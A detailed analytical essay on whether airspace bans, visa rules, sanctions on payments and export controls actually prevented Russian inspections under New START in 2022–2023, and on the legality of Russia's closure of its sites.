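An Il-96 could bring Lavrov to New York, so one could probably have brought inspectors to Washington, although a minister's visit differs from an inspection. As host of the UN, the United States has a separate legal duty not to impede delegates travelling to UN headquarters, and the two governments have weeks to arrange the flight. But the United States had also promised under New START to admit inspectors, and a route over the high seas does not need weeks of negotiation with third countries.

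Planes that collected expelled diplomats also got through. In early March 2022, days after the American ban began, a Russian government aircraft picked up members of Russia's UN mission whom the United States had ordered to leave. The State Department said it had approved the flight as a special exception. On 3 July, less than a month after closing its airspace to Lavrov, Bulgaria let two Russian planes fly to Sofia and take home dozens of embassy staff it had expelled.

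The Bulgarian case shows how much permission depended on what each government wanted. Bulgaria was eager for the diplomats to leave and did not want to help Lavrov visit Belgrade. American allies had a reason to help Russian inspectors, since the United States wanted inspections to resume, but a Russian planner could not have counted on that help.

President Vladimir Putin's flight to Alaska in August 2025 is the best demonstration of the Pacific route. He flew roughly 3,200 kilometers from Magadan, in the Russian Far East, to a military base in Anchorage without crossing a third country. Washington made an exception to its ban on Russian aircraft, which was still in place. The trip came three years after the dispute and at the American president's invitation, so it is not evidence of how the Biden administration would have treated an inspection flight. It does confirm that geography was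 no obstacle. San Francisco is about another 3,200 kilometers from Anchorage, mostly over the Gulf of Alaska and the Pacific, so even a heavily loaded Il-76 could have made the trip by refueling in Anchorage.

### Ryabkov's demand for written assurances

The U.S. State Department answered publicly in a March 2023 fact sheet, *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty*, that Russia's designated airplanes had "viable air routes" to the United States. The fact sheet did not name the routes or explain whether they crossed allied territory.

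By then, Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, had described the American position differently. He told the daily Izvestia in December 2022 that Washington had "hinted" that it would reach agreement with the allies that had closed their airspace, and had sent other signals that everything would be settled. But he argued that the arrangement had to work smoothly and reliably, and should be "committed to paper," according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

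If Ryabkov described the hints correctly, they suggest that American officials saw the allies' bans as a problem worth solving, which fits poorly with the claim that nothing prevented Russia from inspecting. But they also suggest that Washington was willing to help, although the treaty did not specifically require it to arrange passage through other countries.

His request was reasonable for any route that crossed allied airspace. The treaty's timetable was tight, so one refusal along the way could ruin a trip. National officials decided whether to grant the European exception, and Canada's notice contained no exception. An informal American hint would not have bound the European governments or Canada. Russia had also seen neighboring countries refuse passage to Lavrov's official plane that June.

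The United States could not sign on its allies' behalf. It could have promised in writing to request permission for each Russian flight, or persuaded Canada and a few European governments to send Russia their own written clearances. The BCC could have worked out such a text at its Cairo meeting, but Russia had called off the meeting ten days before TASS published Ryabkov's remarks.

In the same interview, Ryabkov complained that the Americans had reduced preparations for the meeting to inspections alone, and raised Russia's older grievance about converted launchers and bombers. The State Department replied in its fact sheet that every topic Russia had identified was on the agenda. Whichever account is right, a written assurance about flights would have given Ryabkov only part of what he wanted.

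It was also unnecessary for the routes over the high seas, where Russia needed permission only from the United States. The treaty already provided that permission in writing.

### The obstacles for American inspectors

Russia also claimed that American inspectors faced nothing comparable. This was mostly true for inspection airplanes. In the START years, American teams had flown to Russia through Germany and Japan, both allies that still accepted US military aircraft in 2022. From Japan, a plane can enter Russian airspace directly from the sea. From Germany, it can fly over Poland and the Baltic states, which did not object to American planes.

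Russia had retaliated with airspace bans. Transport Canada lists Canada, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and the EU members among the countries affected, but not the United States, though Russia also closed its airspace to American airlines that March. The bans burdened Western carriers, and Canadian airlines had to fly longer routes to Asia, sometimes with a fuel stop. New START, however, obliged Russia to clear American inspection airplanes and the United States to clear Russian ones.

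One British rule did affect flights to Russia. From 5 April 2022, Britain's airspace restrictions applied to aircraft of any nationality whose flight plan included a Russian airfield. An American plane flying directly from the United States to Moscow through British airspace would therefore also have needed British permission. The United States could expect Britain, a close ally, to grant it, and a team that changed planes or filed a new flight plan in Germany would have avoided the rule.

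Direct commercial flights between Russia and the United States had ended, and Russia's own bans prevented European airlines from carrying American inspectors to Moscow. A team from either side that wanted to fly commercially had to connect through a country that still had flights to both, such as Turkey. Russian inspectors taking these routes also faced visa problems.

The closures put Russia at a disadvantage, but a limited one. American inspection airplanes could follow much the same routes as before, while Russian ones had to make a detour or ask unfriendly governments for permission to cross their airspace.

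### Longer flights and uncertain permits

The airspace bans made Russian inspections slower and more expensive, and they left the shorter routes dependent on governments that had published no clear rule for such flights. Russia could fairly call this a loss of parity, but its stronger claim, that the bans in practice deprived it of the right to inspect, was wrong. An Il-96 could still reach both American points of entry without entering a third country's airspace, and Lavrov landed in New York while the two governments were still arguing.

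The bans left some risk that a plane in trouble over the Atlantic would be stranded in Canada or Europe, and some doubt about which corridors the Americans would open. The two governments could have dealt with both problems without asking any ally to lift its ban. The State Department could have published a specific route over the Pacific, and Russia could have tested it by announcing an inspection and filing a flight plan.

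## Transit visas, payments and equipment

A Russian inspection airplane that stayed over the high seas would not have landed in a third country, so nobody on board would have needed a transit visa. Visas mattered if the plane had to stop on the way, or if the inspectors used their treaty right to fly on an airliner. With no direct flights left, inspectors flying commercially had to change planes in a transit state, where New START gave them no right of entry.

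### American visas and transit visas

The visas that the United States had to issue to Russian inspectors covered only American territory, so a team that stopped on the way might also need a transit visa. The two sides were often talking about different visas. When the Biden administration said that Russian inspectors "have the necessary visas," as quoted by Bugos, it presumably meant American ones, since it issued no others. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, complained on 23 August 2022 about transit visas for inspectors and flight crews. He also said that the State Department's assurances were untrue, TASS reported. Both governments could have been right about visas, because an inspector could hold a valid American visa and still lack the transit visa needed for an overnight stop in Reykjavik.

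The Russian crews Antonov mentioned would have needed transit visas only if an inspection airplane was going to land in a third country for fuel or rest, since airlines have their own crews. This part of the complaint overlapped with the one about closed airspace, because crew visas would not have helped if a country refused to let the plane in and would not have been needed if the plane flew around it.

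### Visas from before the pandemic

Inspectors' visas had to be valid for at least 24 months. Russia last announced an inspection on 25 February 2020, shortly before the pause, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). A 24-month visa issued that week would have expired in February 2022. By August 2022, Russian inspectors could have relied on visas from before the pause only if the United States had issued them for longer than 24 months.

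According to the same fact sheet, on 1 June 2023 the department revoked "existing visas" that it had issued to Russian inspectors and aircrew. The United States had probably kept issuing visas while inspections were on hold, because a visa from before the pause would have had to last more than three years to still be valid on that date. The department also denied "pending applications," which suggests that Russia had kept applying.

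The fact sheet does not give how many visas were valid or when the applications were made. One trip required no more than ten inspectors and ten crew members, so a few dozen valid visas would have been enough to begin inspections, even if most of the 300 people on the Russian list had none. Long delays in processing the remaining applications would have given Russia a fair complaint against Washington, but its Foreign Ministry made no such complaint in its August 2022 statement.

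Ordinary Russians did have great trouble getting American visas. The US embassy in Moscow had stopped handling most applications for non-diplomatic travel in May 2021, after Russia moved to bar it from employing local staff. This may be one reason some accounts of the dispute blamed American visas.

### Changing planes in Istanbul or Dubai

Several countries with flights to Russia, including Turkey, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, let Russian citizens enter without a visa for short stays. Passengers who only changed planes there did not have to pass border control. Airlines flew from Istanbul and Dubai to both Washington and San Francisco, the two American points of entry for inspectors under the treaty. Belgrade was less useful because its only American route in 2022 went to New York, which was not a point of entry.

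As in Kamchatka, a team could have waited in Istanbul while Moscow announced the visit, so the stopover would not necessarily have given the Americans more warning.

Russia's complaint about transit visas was therefore weak where commercial travel was concerned. The route through Istanbul or Dubai still had drawbacks:

- Turkey or the Emirates could change their entry rules at any time, and an airline could cancel a route.
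- Police in a transit state, where the inspectors had no treaty immunity, could search their luggage and read their notes on the way home, although Russia could have sent sensitive papers by diplomatic bag, which other countries have a duty to protect in transit.
- A team on an airliner had to follow the airline's timetable, and one missed connection could upset the arrival time that Russia had announced.

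American teams could avoid all this by flying through allied countries on their own government's aircraft.

### EU visa rules before and after September 2022

The European Union tightened its visa rules for Russians in two steps, and the first mattered more to officials. A 2007 agreement had made short-stay visas cheaper and quicker to get. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU's Council suspended parts of the agreement for official delegations, holders of diplomatic passports, senior politicians and judges, and business people. Other Russians kept the benefits until 12 September, when the Council suspended the whole agreement, as Lexgo's *War in Ukraine* (2022) reported.

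The European Commission explained the changes to consulates in two sets of instructions, *Providing guidelines on the implementation of Council Decision (EU) 2022/333* (2022) in May and *Providing guidelines on general visa issuance in relation to Russian applicants* (2022) in September. Inspectors would most naturally have counted as members of an official delegation, and some may have had diplomatic passports. The rules for them changed as follows:

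| | Before 28 February 2022 | From 28 February 2022 | From 12 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic passport | No visa needed | Visa needed | Visa needed |
| Fee for official delegations | None | €80 | €80 |
| Time for a decision | 10 days | Normally 15 days | Up to 45 days where necessary |
| Supporting documents | Simplified | Full set | Full set, and consulates could ask for more |
| Multiple-entry visas | Under the terms of the agreement | Consulates could shorten their validity | Commission advised against long validity |

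The Russian ministry was right that transit countries had tightened their visa rules. An inspector with a diplomatic passport could have crossed the EU without a visa in January 2022, but by March he needed one and had to give his fingerprints. The September changes came a month after Russia closed its sites, so they cannot explain that decision, although they could have made it harder to resume inspections.

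The waiting time for visas was a more serious obstacle than the fee, which would have come to only €24,000 for all 300 inspectors on the Russian list. Even ten days was too long for a team that applied after its government had decided on a trip, so inspectors would have needed European visas in advance, preferably for several entries. With single-entry visas, they would have had to apply again before every journey, and each round of applications could have revealed that Russia was planning a visit.

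A Russian inspector might also have had trouble meeting the other conditions. The European Commission told consulates to consider whether applicants had links to people under EU sanctions. Many inspectors were military officers, and the EU had sanctioned their defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, shortly before the invasion. Consulates could reject travel insurance from a Russian company. They also had to consider that applicants might not have enough money for their stay because they might be unable to use Russian bank cards in Europe. Wired-Gov's *Guidelines on general visa issuance in relation to Russian applicants* (2022) noted that after Russia began mobilizing men for the war, the Commission called for stricter security checks on visa applicants and tighter border controls.

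A team could not count on getting a European visa during a stopover either. The Commission told consulates not to routinely accept applications from Russians passing through Serbia, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, and to send applicants to the consulate responsible for their place of residence.

Both sets of instructions left consulates some flexibility. A consulate could accept an incomplete application, or issue a visa for a limited territory to someone who did not meet the usual conditions, for reasons of national interest or because of international obligations. Germany and Iceland had no obligations under New START, so national interest would have been the better argument. European governments wanted the treaty to survive and could have let inspectors through on that ground, but they were not required to.

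The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* argued that exceptions to the restrictions on Russian flights and visas were possible in special circumstances, which could clearly include treaty obligations. This was correct for American airspace and visas, and New START already required such exceptions. But Washington could not grant exceptions to another country's visa rules.

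Russia had also suspended its simplified visa process for official EU and US delegations as of 4 April 2022, according to BAL's *Simplified visa issuance suspended for certain travelers* (2022). This should have made little difference to American inspectors, because New START still required Russia to issue them visas.

### Paying for fuel and services

The August statement did not mention payments, although it referred to "other issues known to the US" that the parties were discussing privately. On 6 October 2022 the newspaper Izvestia published further comments from the ministry. According to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *US and Russia make headway in nuclear talks* (2022), the ministry said that Western sanctions had caused transit visa problems and "difficulties with making payments for services during inspections." It added that all this effectively blocked Russia from inspecting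 unimpeded. It also reported "significant progress" in the talks.

TASS's *Media*, a press review that covered the Izvestia article, left out the payment problem. Ryabkov was more specific the following February, when he said that the American financial system did not accept Russian bank cards for the costs of inspectors' stays, according to TASS's *Russia notes US statements on removing obstacles to inspections under New START*.

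The largest bill would have been for the airplane. The inspecting party had to pay for fuel and servicing at the point of entry, and the *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the plane's commander to pay the servicing costs. An Il-96 might need about 90 tonnes of fuel for the flight home, which would have cost roughly $100,000 at 2022 prices. The hosts provided meals, hotel rooms at the point of entry and vehicles at the inspection site, so inspectors did not have to find a hotel or car rental firm that would take their cards, regardless of what the two governments later charged each other.

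Russian cards stopped working abroad in March 2022 because Visa and Mastercard, both private companies, suspended their business in Russia under political pressure and amid sanctions. Visa and Mastercard cards from American banks stopped working in Russia at the same time, so an American aircraft commander could not have used one to pay for fuel in Moscow or Ulan-Ude. The ministry's claim that American officials had no such problems was wrong on this point, unless Russian airports had made another arrangement for them.

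The main American sanctions rules on Russia, in part 587 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, froze the assets of named people, companies and banks, including VTB and, from April 2022, Sberbank. A separate directive prohibited most dealings with Russia's central bank, finance ministry and sovereign wealth fund. A transfer from the finance ministry, or through Sberbank, would therefore have needed permission. But the rules did not ban all payments from the Russian state, and a payment through a bank that was not under sanctions could have been legal.

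Otherwise prohibited payments could be permitted in at least two ways. The sanctions allowed US government employees and contractors to make transactions on official business, which should have covered military staff taking payment for refueling a Russian plane. The Treasury could also issue a specific licence for one payment or a series of them. It published dozens of general licences, which permit a class of transactions without an application, for subjects such as energy, food and telecommunications, but apparently none for treaty inspections.

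Even a legal payment could fail, because banks often refuse Russian business that the sanctions allow. The fees are small, and a mistake could bring a large fine. A commercial fuel supplier in Washington might have been just as cautious. Without a licence that named New START, a Russian commander had no document to show a bank or supplier.

The Russian embassy in Washington might have paid the bill if its American bank cooperated. The crew could also have brought cash, although this would have been an unusual way to pay for jet fuel. An American order of March 2022 prohibited sending dollar banknotes to Russia but not bringing them to the United States. The easiest solution was probably for each government to pay the other's aircraft expenses at its own airports and settle the difference later, which the BCC could have agreed on.

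On 1 February 2023 Cara Abercrombie, an arms control official at the White House, said that the administration would take steps to remove "potential" obstacles to Russian inspections. Five days later Ryabkov told reporters that Russia had taken note, but that the offer was "irrelevant now" because Moscow was not considering a return to inspections. He added that the issue went beyond visas and bank cards. The two governments could have solved the payment problem in a few weeks, but by February 2023 doing so would not have brought the inspectors back.

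### Moving the inspection equipment

Inspectors used equipment ranging from measuring tapes to radiation detectors. They did not have to bring all of it on every flight, because they could store it in sealed containers at the point of entry. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, neither side could access the stored equipment unless representatives of both were present.

Export controls could become a problem when a party first sent equipment across a border, replaced a broken device or took one home for repair. American export rules apply to all goods in the United States, including foreign ones, so a Russian detector stored near Washington could need American permission to return to Russia. After the invasion, the United States restricted exports of many kinds of electronics to Russia, usually with a presumption that it would refuse a licence.

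If inspections had resumed in the autumn of 2022, export controls on equipment might soon have become an issue. Any Russian equipment in the United States had been in storage for more than two years and would probably have needed new batteries and calibration. Refusing to let Russia service it would have been hard to reconcile with the US duty to facilitate inspections, but a customs officer would still have looked for an exception in the export rules. Those rules have an exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there was no equivalent that mentioned New START by name. They also allow the US government to ship items for its own official use, which would have helped American teams travelling to Russia.

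Inspectors on commercial flights would also have faced customs controls in the countries where they changed planes. A team carrying a radiation detector through Istanbul, for example, would have been subject to Turkish customs law. Sending equipment on an inspection airplane avoided this, as long as the plane did not land on the way.

The Russian ministry did not complain about equipment in its August statement, and there is no sign that either country had blocked any. The risk was a delay over spare parts after inspections resumed.

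### The UN disarmament visa dispute

Russia had some reason to worry about how the United States used visas. In 2019 it objected that the United States had not issued a visa to Konstantin Vorontsov, who was to lead the Russian delegation at the UN Disarmament Commission, which meets in New York and is open to all UN members. Russia refused to let the session proceed without him, and the commission could not hold its formal meetings that year.

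The dispute resumed in October at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. Russia said Vorontsov and other delegates still had no visas. It proposed moving the committee's next session to Europe, but members voted this down.

Russia believed the United States was abusing its position as host. The 1947 UN Headquarters Agreement requires the United States to let delegates reach the UN regardless of its relations with their governments, and to issue their visas as quickly as possible. American officials replied that the United States took these duties seriously and that visa records were confidential. They added that complaints belonged in the UN Committee on Relations with the Host Country and should not hold up work on disarmament. The United States has long claimed a right to refuse delegates on security grounds, but Russia does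 not accept this claim.

Visa disputes at the UN continued during the argument over New START. On 19 September 2022, six weeks after Russia closed its nuclear sites, Sputnik's *Russia to Insist on Launching Arbitration Against US Over Visas* (2022) reported that Moscow would press UN Secretary-General António Guterres to begin arbitration against the United States.

These cases make Russia's distrust easier to understand, but New START gave inspectors better protection than UN delegates had. A delegate often applies shortly before a meeting, so a slow decision has the same effect as a refusal. Inspectors received their visas long before any trip, and the United States could reject an inspector only on grounds listed in the treaty. Inspectors who were new to the list or whose visas had expired had less protection, because their applications could still be delayed.

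The Disarmament Commission episode also resembles what Russia did in 2022. Both times, Russia complained about travel restrictions and responded by stopping the activity itself, for Americans as well as Russians. In 2019, unlike in 2022, it could name the person whom the United States had kept out.

### The American measures of June 2023

On 1 June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian New START inspectors and aircrew, denied pending applications and cancelled the standing clearance numbers for Russian inspection airplanes. This left no lawful route for a Russian team to enter the country for a New START inspection. Until then, the main obstacles had been outside the United States, and Russia had never tested them by announcing a trip.

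The US Department of State described these steps as countermeasures against Russia's continuing violations and said it had told Russia about them in advance.

For almost ten months, Russia had refused to admit American inspectors while the United States kept its visas and clearances in force for Russian ones, so Moscow could in principle have inspected American bases while keeping its own closed. The June measures ended that imbalance and closely matched the violation, since the United States was now withholding the same kind of access that Russia had denied. They did not stop any known visit, because Russia had declared the treaty suspended three months earlier and was not preparing to send anyone.

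The US visa refusals weakened the American argument. Before June, US officials could tell Russia to announce an inspection and see whether its team got through. Afterwards they could not, and Russia could truthfully say that the United States was refusing visas to its inspectors, even though Russia had closed its own sites first.

Washington stressed that it could reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance, but doing so would have taken time. At the pace the treaty had set for the first visas in 2011, Russian inspectors could have waited up to a month for new ones before traveling. Their airplanes would also have needed new clearance numbers.

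## Whether the obstacles justified or explained Russia's refusal

The travel restrictions might have given Russia a legal right to close its sites to inspectors, and they might have been its real reason for doing so. Either could be true without the other, because a government can use a sound legal argument to hide its motives, or act on a genuine grievance that gives it no legal right to do so.

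### The temporary exemption clause

In August 2022 Russia said that the treaty itself allowed it to close its sites, under paragraph 5 of the general provisions in the Protocol's part on inspections. It did not say that it was suspending the treaty or retaliating for an American breach. *Temporary Measures*, an article on the Russian defense website DFNC, quotes the paragraph's opening words, which let the inspected party make temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty." That party had to notify the other through diplomatic channels and explain its reasons. Russia sent the notification and published an explanation the same day.

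The wording gave Russia a respectable argument. A war, a pandemic and the closure of most of Europe's airspace were exceptional by any ordinary standard. The Russian Foreign Ministry said it aimed to restore the equality of the parties, which is consistent with a treaty that gave them equal rights. It promised to reopen the sites, so the exemption was temporary at least in intention. Neither the opening words nor the American commentary on the paragraph sets a time limit or a maximum number of facilities.

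The State Department rejected this reading in January 2023. It called Russia's use of the clause invalid because the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had cited no such conditions, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* supports the department. According to this commentary, the two sides wanted to be able to keep inspectors away from facilities involved in operations that were important to national security but unrelated to the US-Russian strategic relationship, and they agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. The commentary gives two non-exhaustive examples: an air base supporting a military operation and a facility badly damaged by a natural disaster.

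The commentary is an American document that Russia never signed, so its description of what "the Parties agreed" is one side's account. The administration also wrote it for senators whose consent it needed, which gave it a reason to make the exemption look narrow. But this was in 2010, when nobody could know which country would first want to close its bases to inspectors, and a narrow reading would have bound the United States as much as Russia.

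Under international law, interpreting a treaty starts with the ordinary meaning of its words, read in good faith and in light of its purpose. Even without the commentary, Russia's use of the clause fits its wording badly. The clause was about facilities, and nothing relevant had happened at the Russian ones. The problems the ministry described lay on the route to Washington. Some were for Canada and the European Union to solve, so "temporarily" could have meant many years. If any serious complaint let a party close every site until the other side resolved it, the right to 18 inspections a year would have been secure only when the two governments got along and needed inspections least.

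COVID-19 was closer to being a condition at the inspection sites, because visiting inspectors could infect the staff. But the ministry cited American case numbers and did not describe an outbreak at any Russian base.

Russia could have defended a smaller exemption more easily. Its heavy bombers, including some based at Engels on the Volga, had fired cruise missiles at Ukraine, and one of the commentary's examples is an air base supporting a military operation. Russia could have exempted Engels for that reason and left its missile bases in Siberia open. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, calls the clause "infrequently used." However either side had used it before, closing all of a country's sites at once because of travel problems abroad differed greatly from both American examples.

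Russia also exempted facilities for exhibitions, at which one side shows the other a new or converted weapon. The American commentary describes the clause as applying only to Type One and Type Two inspections, so this part of Russia's decision had an even weaker basis.

### Parity and the obstacles that third states created

More broadly, Russia argued that the whole treaty was reciprocal. Each country opened its bases because the other did, so, in Russia's view, a country that could not inspect should not have to admit inspectors.

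The treaty's text gives this argument limited support. Under Article IX, quoted by the U.S. State Department, the two countries exchanged telemetry, the data that missiles send back by radio during test flights, "on a parity basis." Article XI, which gives each party the right to inspect, has no such phrase. The negotiators could have made one side's performance depend on the other's for inspections, as they did for telemetry, but they did not. The Russian ministry wrote only that parity had been "implied" when the parties agreed on the treaty.

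In 2023 Russia also relied on the preamble, in which the two countries expressed their wish for a relationship based on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A preamble helps lawyers interpret the articles that follow, but it does not normally create duties of its own. It would also be odd to treat a commitment to openness as a reason for closing bases to inspectors.

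Russia's greater difficulty is that third states had created most of the obstacles. If Norway refuses to let a Russian inspection airplane through, Russia loses time and perhaps the whole trip, but the United States has not broken a promise, and Russia promised the United States access to Russian bases. International law sometimes holds one state responsible for another's conduct, for instance when it directs or coerces the other state into breaking an obligation, but Norway and Canada had no obligations under New START.

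The ministry tried to tie the restrictions to the United States by calling them "Washington-inspired." The order of events gives this claim little support, because Canada and the EU closed their airspace a few days before the United States did. American officials may well have encouraged their allies in private, but that would fall well short of directing the closures.

Russia had a better argument, though the ministry only hinted at it. The United States had a duty to facilitate Russian inspections, and every state must carry out its treaties in good faith. If Washington urged its allies to close their skies, did not seek an exception for inspectors and then insisted on restarting inspections at once, Russia could fairly say that the United States was doing too little. But routes over the high seas remained, and Ryabkov himself later said that Washington had hinted at an arrangement with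 the allies. On those facts, the United States was at worst slow to help, and the obvious remedy was a meeting of the BCC.

Parity still mattered politically, and a party that no longer found the bargain acceptable could withdraw from New START on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from the limits on its weapons as well. By refusing inspections instead, Russia kept the limits on American forces and dropped the part of the treaty it disliked.

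The United States used similar language in June 2023, when it stopped most of its own notifications. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the step would uphold reciprocity, which he called "a key tenet of strategic arms control." Both governments thus agreed that one side should not enjoy rights that it denied to the other. They disagreed about who had denied them first, and American inspectors could cite a documented refusal.

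### Breach, countermeasures and changed circumstances

When another party breaches a treaty, the injured state has two main lawful ways to stop performing its own obligations. It can suspend or end the treaty, or take countermeasures while the treaty stays in force.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the conditions for suspending a treaty. Russia is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. Under the convention, one party to a bilateral treaty may suspend it if the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The suspending party must give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections.

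The rules on countermeasures come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state may take countermeasures only in response to an actual breach by the state it targets, and only to bring that state back into compliance. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The state taking them must first call on the other to comply, and it must also follow any procedure the two have for settling disputes.

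Russia's closure of its sites would have passed some of these tests. Refusing inspectors is a clearly proportionate response to having one's own inspectors refused, and Russia could have reversed the closure in a day. If the United States had turned back a Russian team in July 2022, Russia would have had a good case for closing its bases as a countermeasure. But the United States had not turned anyone back, and in August the ministry did not accuse it of breaching the treaty.

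Russia's refusal to meet in Cairo further weakened its case. The Protocol required the Bilateral Consultative Commission to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. After Russia announced its suspension, Washington proposed an emergency session in March 2023, and Russia promptly rejected that too. The commission could only discuss disputes, not decide them. Lawyers might therefore disagree over whether it counts as a settlement procedure, but it was the only such forum the treaty had.

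In February 2023 Russia changed its legal argument. Its ministry now said that the United States was in material breach, and most of the argument concerned weapons and the war. On travel, it said only that Western restrictions had "impaired the efficiency" of verification, whereas six months earlier it had said that they were in practice depriving Russia of its right to inspect. The later claim was weaker, because a party can have a complaint about less efficient inspections without having lost the right to conduct them.

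The dispute over converted weapons was potentially much more serious. The United States reported in May 2023 that it had 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers on 1 March, exactly the treaty limit. Adding the 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers whose conversion Russia disputed would have brought the total to 897. If Russia had been right about all of them, the United States would have been well over one of the treaty's central limits, and Russia could plausibly have called that a material breach.

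The U.S. State Department replied that the converted launchers and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. It added that the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures to address Russia's concerns about the submarine launchers, and that Russian inspectors could use these measures during visits. Russia's own inspectors could therefore have helped settle its strongest legal complaint.

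The Russian ministry also argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. It said the United States now sought a "strategic defeat" of Russia, contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble. The Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty on this ground only if the change removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed its remaining duties. Hostility between the parties does not easily meet that test in an arms control treaty, which rivals sign because they distrust each other. The duties had also changed little, since counting reentry vehicles on a missile was the same task in 2023 as in 2011.

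A state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against other states, and Russia owes that duty to all UN members, including the United States. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion of Ukraine as a violation of the Charter. The hostility Russia complained of was largely a response to the invasion.

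Washington was careful about its own legal position. It rejected the Russian suspension in a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023, then took countermeasures rather than suspend the treaty itself. Korda points out that American officials also distinguished between noncompliance, a serious but informal finding that a party can often put right, and a material breach, which goes against the treaty's purpose. In January 2023 they accused Russia only of noncompliance, which left Russia a chance to return to compliance. By June the US Department of State was accusing Russia of "ongoing violations," though it still said it was committed to carrying out the treaty in full.

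New START provided for no court or arbitrator to rule on these claims, so each government judged its own case. Russia's ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, maintained that Moscow had observed the treaty "irreproachably," according to the Russian International Affairs Council. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, concluded that both the exemption and the failure to hold the BCC meeting breached Russia's obligations. Its conclusion about the exemption looks right even on a generous reading of the clause. The travel problems gave Russia good reason to demand a meeting and practical help, but they did not entitle it to close every site to inspection.

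### The American intelligence memo

*Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022) is a two-page memo giving US intelligence analysts' view of Russia's motives, dated 12 August, four days after Russia closed its sites. The National Intelligence Council wrote it for the US government on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, declassified the memo in September 2024, with parts blacked out.

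The analysts judged that Russia had probably stopped inspections out of frustration with American military and intelligence support for Ukraine. They thought the Kremlin probably believed that citing COVID-19 and overflight restrictions would let it keep stalling until it had achieved its aims in Ukraine and help it blame the United States. On this account, the logistical complaints served Moscow mainly as an excuse.

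But the analysts also gave the complaints some weight of their own. They listed four considerations that had probably played a part in the decision:

- growing frustration over American support for Ukraine
- doubts about the value of diplomacy with Washington
- a suspicion that Washington was using the restart of inspections to make Russia look uncooperative
- uncertainty about whether Russia could support inspections logistically under sanctions and restrictions on its aircraft

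Logistics could have been both a real concern and a pretext. A Russian planner might honestly have doubted that an inspection airplane would get through, while the planner's superiors found that doubt convenient. The memo does not say how much the uncertainty mattered, but its summary puts frustration over Ukraine first and omits logistics.

The public version contains little evidence for these judgments, presumably because most of it is redacted. In American intelligence writing, "probably" conventionally means a likelihood of about 55 to 80 percent, so the analysts were far from certain. They also had only a few days of Russian behavior after the decision to assess. Still, the memo deserves more weight than a press statement, because the analysts wrote it in secret for officials who had asked for an assessment and had no obvious reason to concede that Russia's practical worries might be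 real.

American officials did not concede this in public. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia's claim about travel was false. This does not strictly contradict the memo, since Russia could be uncertain about a trip that was in fact possible. According to Korda, Cara Abercrombie, the White House arms control official, said that the United States had done everything in its power to remove limitations on Russian inspectors arising from the pandemic and sanctions, which implies that some limitations had existed.

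The analysts' forecasts were partly right. They thought that Russia was probably not preparing to abandon New START and might resume inspections when conditions improved. Russia never formally withdrew and said that it would keep to the limits, but it suspended the treaty six months later and never let the inspectors back. The analysts also warned in the memo that Moscow might become less willing to work through problems with the treaty if it kept blaming the United States for its battlefield failures. Russian forces retreated from most of the Kharkiv region in September and from the city of Kherson in November, and the Cairo meeting collapsed later that month. This sequence is consistent with the warning but does not prove that the retreats caused the cancellation.

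### How Russia's explanation changed

On 9 August, Ryabkov repeated that sanctions made Russian inspections unreasonably difficult, but said that the American notice of an inspection "worked as the trigger" for the decision and looked like "an outright provocation," according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*.

This explains the timing of Russia's refusal better than its cause. The airspace bans were more than five months old by then, and Russia had not closed any facilities to inspectors in response. It did not need to while no American team was coming. The two governments had been discussing how to restart inspections since mid-2021, and a notice in the middle of those talks would have annoyed officials who thought that the practical questions were still open. However, the treaty did not require the United States to wait for an agreement.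 The United States had ended the mutual pause in June, and the Protocol required only 32 hours' notice.

Eryn MacDonald of the Union of Concerned Scientists drew a different conclusion from Ryabkov's remark. She called the official explanation "disingenuous" and suggested that Russia feared giving Americans access to its military sites while the United States was helping Ukraine in the war. She found the sudden prospect of inspectors arriving within days a more convincing reason than sanctions, though she thought Russia was surely annoyed about those too. If she was right, solving the travel problem would not have reopened the sites to inspectors.

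For a while, Russian officials behaved as though they wanted a solution. Igor Vishnevetsky, a senior arms control official at the ministry, said in August that he expected discussions and that the Americans would need time to decide what they were willing to do. In October the ministry reported significant progress on the practical questions. This is the best evidence that the complaint was more than a pretext, because a government that only wanted to stall would have had little reason to announce progress.

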